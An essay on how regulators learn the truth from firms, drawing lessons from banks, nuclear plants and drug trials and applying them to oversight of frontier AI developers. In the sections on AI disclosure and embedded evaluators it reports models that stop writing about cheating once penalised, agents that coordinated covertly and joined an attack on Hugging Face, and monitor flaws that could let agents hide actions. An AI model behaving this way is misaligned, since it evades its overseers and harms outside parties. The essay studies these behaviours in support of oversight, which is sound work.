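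Information disclosed to a regulator does not automatically become public. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* used antidepressant trial data requested from the FDA, but the agency left out key figures for nine trials that had failed to show a benefit. For decades the FDA also kept its refusal letters confidential, which left sponsors to explain why it had turned them down. In 2015 FDA staff found that companies' press releases omitted most of the reasons. The agency began publishing the letters in July 2025, starting with more than 200. An AI assessor could also publish her objections, so that a developer can't describe a serious dispute as a request for more paperwork.

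### Banks that understate their risk

A duty to report a judgement is harder to enforce than a duty to report a fact. Banks that trade in shares, bonds and currencies estimate how much they could lose in a day, a figure called value-at-risk. At the usual 99% level, a bank that reports $100 million claims it will lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred. Regulators multiply the figure, normally by three, to set how much capital the bank must hold against trading losses, so a lower estimate saves the bank money.

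Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic underreporting of bank risk*, tested whether this affects what banks report, using data from the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. They counted the days on which each bank lost more than its own estimate. *Is bank risk under-reported?* (World Economic Forum, 2015) explains that a bank that takes bigger risks should report a bigger estimate, but its losses shouldn't exceed that estimate any more often. If they do so more often when the bank is short of capital, the bank is probably understating its risk.

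In the first draft of the paper, Begley and colleagues reported that after a substantial fall in a bank's capital (one standard deviation), its losses exceeded its estimate three times as often in the following quarter. The problem was worse at banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under stress. They conclude that the reports "become least informative precisely when they matter the most".

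Regulators penalise bad estimates, but on the scale that Begley and colleagues set out, the penalty can be too small to cancel the benefit of understating risk. A bank with up to four bad days in a year keeps the multiplier of 3, and one with ten or more goes up to 4. Suppose an honest estimate would be $100 million, so that the bank needs $300 million of capital. If it reports $70 million instead, it needs $210 million, or $280 million at the highest multiplier. On this formula, any bank that understates its risk by more than a quarter needs less capital than if it had reported honestly, even if it gets the highest multiplier. Supervisors can also order a bank to correct its model, which may deter banks more.

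This matters for AI because much of what a developer has to report is also a judgement, such as the chance that a model could help someone build a weapon. The bank's estimate can be checked against trading results every day, but a developer's estimate of a rare catastrophe may go untested until the catastrophe happens.

### Davis-Besse

The case of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows what can happen when a regulator relies on a false report. In the spring of 2001, inspections at a plant in South Carolina revealed large cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. That August, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the operators of similar plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year or explain why it was safe to wait. An inspection required shutting the reactor down, and FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until its next refuelling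 stop the following spring.

According to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the company sent the commission five letters arguing that its past inspections were good enough. Prosecutors alleged that the company's staff had claimed to inspect parts of the lid that nobody could inspect, and to have completed checks for acid corrosion that they had not finished. The commission's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant down, but they settled for a shutdown in mid-February 2002.

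In March, workers found a pineapple-sized hole in the lid. Acid in the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through six inches of steel, down to a thin lining that was never meant to hold the pressure. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, says the lining had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

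FirstEnergy's nuclear company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the commission. It agreed to pay $28 million, which reflected the revenue it had earned through the deception. The commission also fined it $5.45 million, the largest fine it had imposed until then, according to the *NRC Statement on Justice Department Davis-Besse Action* (2006). The plant stayed shut for two years. A penalty equal to the gain is a weak deterrent for a firm that thinks it might not be caught, though the long shutdown probably cost FirstEnergy much more.

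False letters were only part of the problem. GAO found that the commission's own inspectors had seen acid deposits on the plant's reactor lid and clogging its air monitors, but hadn't realised what they meant. The commission had also inspected the operator less and asked it fewer questions because it had rated it a good performer. The commission's inspector general blamed the delay largely on concern for FirstEnergy's finances. ENR reported that the commission's chairman called this charge "seriously inaccurate and misleading".

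The commission complained that GAO had overlooked how heavily the commission must rely on operators for complete and accurate information. GAO replied that the commission should not rely too much on operators' duty to provide it. GAO seems right, since the duty was in force throughout and did not stop the letters, though it did give prosecutors a case afterwards. A disclosure duty works mainly by making people afraid to lie. An assessor who receives a signed statement still has to check the parts that the decision depends on.

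### Disclosure laws for AI developers

Lawmakers have begun to impose such duties on the developers of the most capable models. California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. In Europe, developers can sign a code of practice that explains how to comply with the EU AI Act. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the three as they stood in January 2026, focusing on systems that a developer uses only inside the company.

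| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover systems used only inside the company? | Yes, if the use is "extensive", which the law does not define | The same | Probably, but nobody has tested this |
| What does the regulator receive about them? | A confidential summary of the risks every quarter | The same | A general description of the developer's safety process; detailed reports only for models placed on the market |
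| How soon must the developer report a serious incident? | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The duty applies throughout the model's life |
| Must developers register? | No | Yes, every two years | Not compared |

California and New York both ask for summaries, so the regulator gets the developer's conclusions without the test results behind them. A drug reviewer who received only summaries could not rerun any of the analyses. California forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither state's law gives the regulator an independent way to check what a developer submits.

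All three regimes also let the developer decide when a model has changed enough to need a fresh report. Suppose a company assesses an internal system in January, then retrains it a little every day and gives it access to more tools. By March the system may be able to do far more, even though the company never considered any single change important. The nuclear rule has the same weakness, because an operator only has to volunteer information it has recognised as significant.

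A regulator may not even know that a system exists. Once a product is on sale, customers complain, researchers test it and competitors take it apart. A system used only by its developer gets none of this scrutiny. It may also be riskier than the public version, since companies often use models internally with fewer safeguards and give them access to company code. A proposed federal law would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and the model itself, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Officials often can't demand the facts that would show whether the law covers a company until they know that it does.

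In the earlier example, buyers could not tell a firm with a bad certificate from a firm with none. A regulator who hears nothing about internal systems is in the same position, because a developer hiding a dangerous system looks the same as one that never built it. Drug reviewers avoid this problem because the sponsor eventually needs their approval to sell the drug. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that the FDA's power rests on its control of entry to the market. A developer that profits from using a system itself never has to seek permission to enter the market.

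New York's register helps a little by identifying the large developers, but it doesn't list the systems they use internally. It is like a register of drug companies that omits their trials. A closer equivalent to trial registration would require developers to register each large training run before it starts, along with the safety tests they plan to carry out on the resulting model. An assessor could then ask for the results of any planned test that the developer hadn't reported. Such a register would need a clear definition of a large run, and developers would have a reason to keep their runs just below the threshold.

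Until then, officials may have to depend on employees. California protects staff who report serious dangers if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while doing other work may not qualify. The state also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. RAISE has no equivalent provisions. Kwon and Casper note that even a protected whistleblower has to recognise the problem, understand that it matters to a regulator and accept the risk to her career. At Davis-Besse, the commission's own inspectors did not recognise the problem.

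### Disclosure by the AI system

Every duty described so far assumes that someone on the other side knows the fact and fears being caught lying about it. FirstEnergy's engineers could have known which parts of the lid they had not inspected, and they could have lost their careers for lying. It is unclear whether an AI system meets either condition.

The simplest form of disclosure is a self-report, in which the assessor asks the system what it can do or why it did something, but the system may be unable to answer accurately. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, artificially activated the internal pattern for a concept inside the company's models and asked them whether they noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best at this, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. Self-reports this unreliable are better than none, but they are a weak basis for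 approving a system whose failure could be dangerous.

A system may also have learned to give answers people like. In late 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to correct for this by training a version of GPT-5 to add a "confession" after each answer, reporting whether it had broken its instructions. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, so admitting a fault carried no penalty. The model usually admitted its faults. But the method can't reveal faults the model hasn't detected, and nobody has shown that it would work on a system with a strong reason to deceive.

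Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it. This reasoning trace is harder to fake than a self-report if the model needs the text to solve the problem. In an experiment OpenAI published in March 2025, a monitoring model that read these traces caught another model cheating on programming tasks far more often than a monitor that saw only its actions. Some traces contained explicit plans to cheat.

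The trace may still leave out what matters. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) describes a test in which researchers added hints to exam questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but newer ones are not necessarily easier to read. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the monitorability of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had fallen, meaning that it was harder to detect misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning.

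Training can make a model disclose less. In the OpenAI experiment, the researchers also penalised the model whenever its trace revealed an intention to cheat. The model went on cheating but stopped writing about it. A bank has a similar incentive to underreport its risk, because its penalty also depends on what it reports.

An assessor can therefore treat an incriminating trace as good evidence of a problem, but a clean one as weak evidence of safety. How weak depends partly on whether the developer has penalised the model for what it wrote in its traces. The developer knows whether it did this, and a court can punish it for lying, so a disclosure duty could usefully cover this.

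## Placing expert inspectors inside the firm

A regulator that relies on disclosure rules learns only what somebody thought to ask for. An inspector who works inside the firm can notice things that no form covers, such as a risk manager whom nobody invites to meetings, and she can keep asking questions until the answers make sense. In a 2015 account of how the Federal Reserve supervises large banks, economists at the New York Fed gave "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" as an example of what examiners ask managers.

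Anyone who places inspectors inside a firm has to decide who employs them, who pays for them, what they may see, how long they stay, what they may publish and what happens when the firm ignores them. American bank and nuclear regulators answered these questions long before anyone proposed embedded evaluators for AI.

### How banks and nuclear plants arrange it

In both industries the inspectors work for a public body. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually posts two resident inspectors to each plant. Large banks get many more. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest banking groups, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which licenses national banks, also keeps examiners there. British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices, since they can call in almost all the documents and people they need.

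A nuclear plant operator must give an inspector immediate access equivalent to a regular employee's, once she has passed the usual identity, security and radiation checks. Its staff may not tell colleagues that she has arrived unless she asks them to. Bank examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank can show examiners legally privileged papers without losing the privilege against anyone else, which removes one excuse for withholding them.

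An inspector needs time to learn how a firm works, but after some years she may start to see its problems the way its managers do. The nuclear commission therefore limits a resident inspector to seven years at one site, and the OCC normally replaces the examiner in charge of a large bank after five. A senior examiner who leaves the government must wait a year before working for a bank she has recently examined.

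Nuclear operators and national banks fund their own supervision through general fees to the agency, so a firm that dislikes a report can't stop the inspector's salary. This protection is weaker in banking, because a national bank can switch to a state licence and pay its fees to the state regulator instead.

The nuclear commission publishes its inspectors' reports, apart from those on security. Bank examination reports are secret, and banks are not allowed to reveal even their own ratings, because regulators fear that a bad rating would start a run. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from seeing when a bank has ignored its examiners for years.

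Both kinds of inspector work for agencies that can stop the business. The nuclear commission can shut down a reactor. A bank examiner usually begins with a private written demand, called a matter requiring attention, and her agency can then issue public orders, fine the bank or remove its managers. Most disputes never get that far, partly because the bank knows the agency has these powers.

### Evidence that inspection works

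Regulators send more inspectors to riskier firms, so a simple comparison would make inspection look harmful. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser avoided this problem by using the Federal Reserve's division of the country into twelve districts. Examiners spend more time on the largest banks in each district, so a mid-sized bank gets more attention if it is among the largest in its district than if its district has many larger banks.

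Compared with similar banks elsewhere, the closely supervised ones made less risky loans, had steadier results and suffered less in downturns. All three economists worked at the New York Fed, which has an interest in showing that supervision works, but it is still striking that these banks didn't grow more slowly or earn less.

In 1983 the regulator of savings banks in Texas, Arkansas and three neighbouring states moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff did not move with it, and it carried out fewer examinations. A second study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021) by John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, found that the savings banks in the district then took more risk than others did, and that more of them failed, at greater cost. The fall in oil prices later in the decade also hurt these states, so the failures are weaker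 evidence than the earlier rise in risk-taking. But the study is a better test than most because the move had nothing to do with how risky the banks already were.

It also matters who does the inspecting. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. More banks failed where state examiners were more lenient. The study found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs at the banks. They seem to have worried more about the local economy, and some had fewer resources.

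All these examiners knew what a bad loan looks like. The studies are therefore good evidence that frequent inspection restrains a firm when the inspectors can recognise trouble, but they don't show what happens when inspectors can't.

### Deference and delay

In 2009 William Dudley, the new president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to work out why its supervision of banks had failed before the financial crisis. Staff told Beim's team that they were afraid to speak up, that the search for consensus diluted what examiners had found, and that examiners deferred too much to the banks. One said capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job. People interviewed after a disaster tend to complain, but the deference is plausible, because examiners rely on a bank's staff to find documents and explain trades and so have a reason not to offend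 them.

The New York Fed then hired specialists who were supposed to be more willing to disagree. One of them, the lawyer Carmen Segarra, joined the team at Goldman Sachs in 2011 and concluded that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change this finding and fired her when she refused. The New York Fed said it bases firing decisions only on performance. A court later dismissed her claim without deciding who was right about Goldman.

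Silicon Valley Bank's examiners, by contrast, had noticed much of the trouble before the bank failed. The bank had put its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. The Federal Reserve's review, led by Michael Barr, counted 31 unresolved supervisory findings at the bank, about three times the average for similar banks. In 2020, 2021 and 2022 examiners identified weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk but didn't issue a formal finding. They decided on stronger action in 2022 and spent seven months preparing it, but the bank failed before they took it.

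Barr's review partly blamed a change in approach in the preceding years, when staff felt pressure to burden banks less and to collect more evidence before acting. The examiners already knew enough to act, so more access or expertise might not have saved the bank.

US regulators have since reached the opposite conclusion from Barr. Michelle Bowman, who took charge of the Fed's supervision in 2025, argued that examiners had spent too much time on procedure and paperwork and too little on serious financial risks. That November the Fed published principles telling examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, and it planned to cut its supervisory staff by about 30% by the end of 2026. The OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had proposed similar limits on formal criticism in October 2025. Barr, still a Fed governor, warned that the changes would weaken supervision.

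Bowman has a point about Silicon Valley Bank, since a long list of findings can obscure the most important one. But her approach would be hard to copy in AI. Bank examiners can measure capital and losses. An AI evaluator may see a hurried review or an unread warning long before anyone can measure the danger, and a rule against criticising procedure would leave the evaluator with nothing to report.

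### Three ways to borrow expertise

Governments have struggled to hire people who understand the most capable AI systems. Three existing arrangements suggest ways to get help from these experts without employing them.

The first is peer review, which American nuclear operators run through their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes people on loan from other plants, so the reviewers have run reactors themselves. INPO grades the plant and reads the grades out at a meeting of the industry's chief executives. The industry's insurer charges lower premiums to plants with good grades.

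The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because operators believed that another accident like Three Mile Island could close them all. That belief gave each company a reason to care about the others' plants, but it wasn't always enough. INPO's expert reviewers criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the nuclear commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and used its power to shut the plant. INPO's criticism helped to force out the company's top managers only after that shutdown.

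After the attack on Hugging Face, AI companies may also suffer for one another's failures. But they compete for the same customers, while American power companies mostly served separate regions and had little to lose by showing one another how they worked. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* says AI developers already worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals.

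The second model is FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator. It can pay more than the civil service and raise money from its members without waiting for Congress. But its record on fraud is poor. In 2009 its own review found that it had missed chances to investigate Allen Stanford, who ran a $7 billion fraud. The government's securities regulator had suspected Stanford since 1997 and hadn't stopped him either, so the case doesn't prove that public inspectors would have done better.

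Free-market critics of the FINRA model fear that large companies will use a private regulator to write rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, argues in a Roosevelt Institute article that self-regulation can't replace a broader public framework. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the government reviews the decision. A similar AI body might therefore be unable to stop a dangerous developer quickly unless a public agency acted with it.

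Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose a third model in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private companies to act as regulators. Each developer would have to hire one of them and obey its rules. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper ways of meeting the target, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that missed it. A small public agency could then oversee work that needs a large and well-paid technical staff. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee.

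One objection is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator, which would give regulators an incentive to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before 2008, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage bonds. Hadfield and Clark would have the government catch lenient regulators by measuring results, which works for common accidents but not for rare ones.

Suppose the target is at most one major incident per 1,000 developer-years, and a private regulator oversees ten developers. A regulator that exactly meets the target will have one incident a century on average, while one that is ten times too lenient will have one every ten years. After five years, the lenient regulator still has about a 60% chance of having had no incidents, so the government could easily renew its licence. For catastrophic risks, the government would therefore have to judge the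 private regulator's methods, which brings back the expertise gap that the market was meant to close.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have so far let outsiders in by agreement. In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw reasoning traces. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. A statement like this is easy to include and helps readers judge how far they can rely on a censored report.

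The Hugging Face attack in July led to a faster and more difficult investigation. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent two days on site at OpenAI at first and six in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In its August report, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation would score them, more than to steal the answers. An outsider could hardly have found this by questioning the model or reading the company's summary.

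Between July 21 and August 11, METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers could speak to some technical staff and view internal code and documents on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI could remove sensitive information and that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

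In September, Anthropic committed to hosting the embedded evaluators that Amodei's essay proposed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised evaluators employee-like access. The two companies then took different approaches.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet. In October Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would bring their own funding. At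 the time, METR was investigating incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, each with a different task. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the agreements as pilots. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with engineers.

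| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Less extensive than METR's own October proposal |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | It can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
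| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's terms are the clearest. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site from early December, with access to at least one internal-only model, raw reasoning traces and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and equipment. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access. In return, Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

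The agreement limits what the public can learn about the most important systems. If Transluce found that the internal-only model deceived its testers, it could not publish the result, but it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted report. A bank examiner's report also stays secret, but it goes to an agency that can fine the bank.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the pilot.

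Apollo's terms on staff statements are stricter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that her team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline, for example, Apollo can't publish this on her word alone. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule is a reasonable guard against publishing careless remarks that may be wrong, but it gives OpenAI a say over the kind of evidence that embedding is supposed to provide.

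The engineer may never get to speak to the assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

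Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the pilots, since OpenAI accepted them voluntarily, but should also say plainly that they don't meet Altman's promise. That seems right, because an employee whose manager had to approve most of her conversations, and who couldn't read the company chat, would learn about many problems late or not at all.

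EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that in December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Without OpenAI's account, it's hard to say whether the company narrowed the work or the two sides had understood the agreement differently.

### What stands behind the evaluators

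Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors can rely on an agency's legal powers, while the evaluators at OpenAI rely on a contract. If OpenAI refuses a request, they can appeal to its executives and the board committee, and then complain in public.

The White House accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, adds some political pressure. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). OpenAI has said its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor would risk embarrassment rather than a fine.

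The EU AI Act gives officials more power. The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for refusing. Officials can use these powers when they have a reason to examine a model, but the Act doesn't place anyone inside the company who could notice such a reason.

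*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising serious concerns. OpenAI's pilots provide such a route, but the longest stated stay is four months. A developer that knows when the evaluators will leave could postpone a risky change until then.

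### Signs of trouble from banking

Some of the weaknesses that Beim found in bank supervision are already visible in AI, most clearly dependence on the firm's goodwill. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while it negotiates access for the second. It has a strong incentive to be honest because its reputation is at stake, but it also has a reason to phrase a harsh finding gently.

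Commercial ties are another sign. Anthropic pays an evaluator that is also its business partner. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but staff at other small evaluators may now wonder how much a developer that liked their work would pay for their companies. OpenAI's terms do include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, the latter also used in banking for examiners who take jobs at banks.

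The pattern seen at Silicon Valley Bank, where inspectors find a problem and nobody fixes it, is harder to detect this early. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities METR and Redwood found that affected its live safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. Bank examiners normally keep a formal concern open until they have checked the fix themselves, and AI evaluators could ask for the same right in their contracts. They could also ask for limits on how long a developer can delay a report. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, but without a deadline it becomes a way to postpone bad news.

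Evaluators have shown little sign so far of coming to share the companies' outlook. Transluce and Apollo have criticised their own access in public, which few bank examiners could do. But the evaluators have been inside for only weeks, and cultural capture in banking usually had years to develop. A developer that approves each evaluator could also, over time, favour the ones it finds agreeable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

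### Inspecting a system that its developer doesn't understand

Resident inspection works best when someone at the firm already knows the answer. At a bank, the loan officer knows which loan is bad, and the inspector has to find that officer and get them to talk. An inspector at an AI developer can learn a great deal from staff, even if nobody knows how the model works. Staff know whether managers overruled the safety team, whether the company repeated a test until the model passed, and whether it penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning traces.

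Interviews can't reveal what nobody at the company has noticed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible. An inspector who was free to question anyone at OpenAI on July 15 might have heard only truthful, reassuring answers. To discover the attack, she would have had to examine the agents' records herself.

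An inspector of AI systems therefore needs to be able to investigate them independently of the people who built them. In October METR said that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have about as much access to the company's code and infrastructure, including the training code, as an employee studying similar questions. With this access, an evaluator can retrain a small model under different conditions to see whether an unwanted behaviour disappears, or search old transcripts for behaviours nobody had thought to look for. She may then learn something the developer doesn't know, but if neither of them has found an ability in a model, that doesn't show the model lacks it.

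The volume of records makes even this difficult. METR and Redwood's investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also admitted that good methods are lacking for overseeing many AI agents working together.

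An evaluator can check the AI's summaries by reading a random sample of the records herself. This helps her estimate how often the summaries are wrong, but she is unlikely to find something rare this way. Suppose that 50 of 70,000 messages reveal a plan to attack another company. If she reads 100 messages at random, she has about a 7% chance of seeing at least one of the 50. She would have to read more than 900 to have an even chance, and she would also have to recognise that the message revealed the plan.

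## Designing tests the counterpart cannot tilt

An assessor who can't get an answer from a firm's files or staff can test the product instead. But the firm then has a reason to influence the test, and often the means. In the diesel emissions scandal, cars contained software that detected official tests and switched the engine to a cleaner mode during them. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) counts this among many cases in which an automated system made a test uninformative, and adds that the impulse to deceive has so far come mostly from people.

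Drug companies design, pay for and run the trials that determine whether they can sell a drug, so they have an especially strong reason to influence the results. Regulators still rely on these trials because they have removed most of the companies' opportunities to bias them.

### How a company can run its own trial and be believed

Suppose a company wants approval for a heart pill that does nothing. It could give the pill to the fitter patients and a placebo to the frailer ones, or let doctors who know who took the pill decide who has improved. It could also measure ten things and report only the ones that improved. Drug regulators have a defence against each of these tactics.

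The company first has to say what would count as success. Under FDA's *New drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations part 4*, it should submit a detailed protocol for each of its later trials, including plans for any changes it expects to make during the trial. In its draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), FDA asks companies to specify the main analysis in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. Companies that test several doses or outcomes also have to allow for the extra chances of succeeding by luck.

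The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) says that drug trials with a comparison group ordinarily assign patients to treatments at random. In a large trial, this makes the two groups similar in age and severity of illness, and in ways nobody has thought to measure. The same rules require precautions against bias by patients, observers and analysts. The usual precaution is blinding, which means these people don't know who is taking the drug.

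Blinding can fail during a trial. The FDA draft gives the example of a drug whose effects reveal who is taking it, tested by how far patients can walk in six minutes. Patients who know they have the real drug may try harder. The agency may then refuse to count the trial as evidence, even if the company followed its protocol.

A company could satisfy all these rules on paper and still invent its data. FDA inspectors therefore visit some of the hospitals and compare the company's figures with the patients' original records. GAO's *Clinical Research* reports that the FDA has been losing the staff who do this and has not evaluated whether its efforts to replace them are working.

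The FDA's reviewers also rerun the company's analysis on the patient data the company must submit. According to a workshop report from the National Academies, reviewers frequently spent half or more of their time checking whether the data were valid.

Regulators who reanalyse trial data find problems that other experts miss. Researchers quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describe a pattern in which a trial achieves its main goal and the FDA then finds serious risks or flaws in the data. They think medical journals' reviewers don't examine raw data strictly enough to catch these problems. Not every regulator reanalyses data routinely. The EMA, Europe's drug regulator, could request data on individual patients but was still running a pilot to see what it would gain from analysing it.

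The company keeps some influence, especially over what it compares its drug with. A new drug looks better beside a poor one. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026), both senior FDA officials at the time, acknowledge that critics have faulted the FDA for letting companies use comparison drugs that Americans no longer take.

An AI assessor can copy much of this procedure. She can have the developer commit to a pass mark before the test, choose the tasks at random from a larger set, and hide from the graders which model wrote which answer. *Certified Safe* proposes something close to a trial protocol, in which the regulator would list the requirements for release while the model is still in training, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. Stein and colleagues recommend that developers also commit in advance to what they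 will do if a model gets a particular result. Otherwise a developer that fails a test can dismiss it afterwards as unimportant.

### When a worthless drug is worth testing

Even a fair test passes some bad products by luck. How much this matters depends on how many companies submit bad products, which depends on what they can earn.

A company that knows its drug is worthless still gains from a trial, on average, if the chance of a false pass times the profit from approval is greater than the cost of the trial. If the trial costs $50 million and approval would bring a profit of $1 billion, the company breaks even at a false-pass rate of 5%. If approval would bring $10 billion, it breaks even at 0.5%. To deter the company, the regulator has to set the rate below the break-even point.

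This rule comes from *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016), which puts the break-even rate at about 15% for an average Phase III trial, the large final trial before approval. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014), an earlier draft, explains why deterrence matters so much. Good ideas are scarce, but anyone can come up with thousands of bad ones. A regulator who already deters bad applications also can't see how many she would receive if she relaxed the test.

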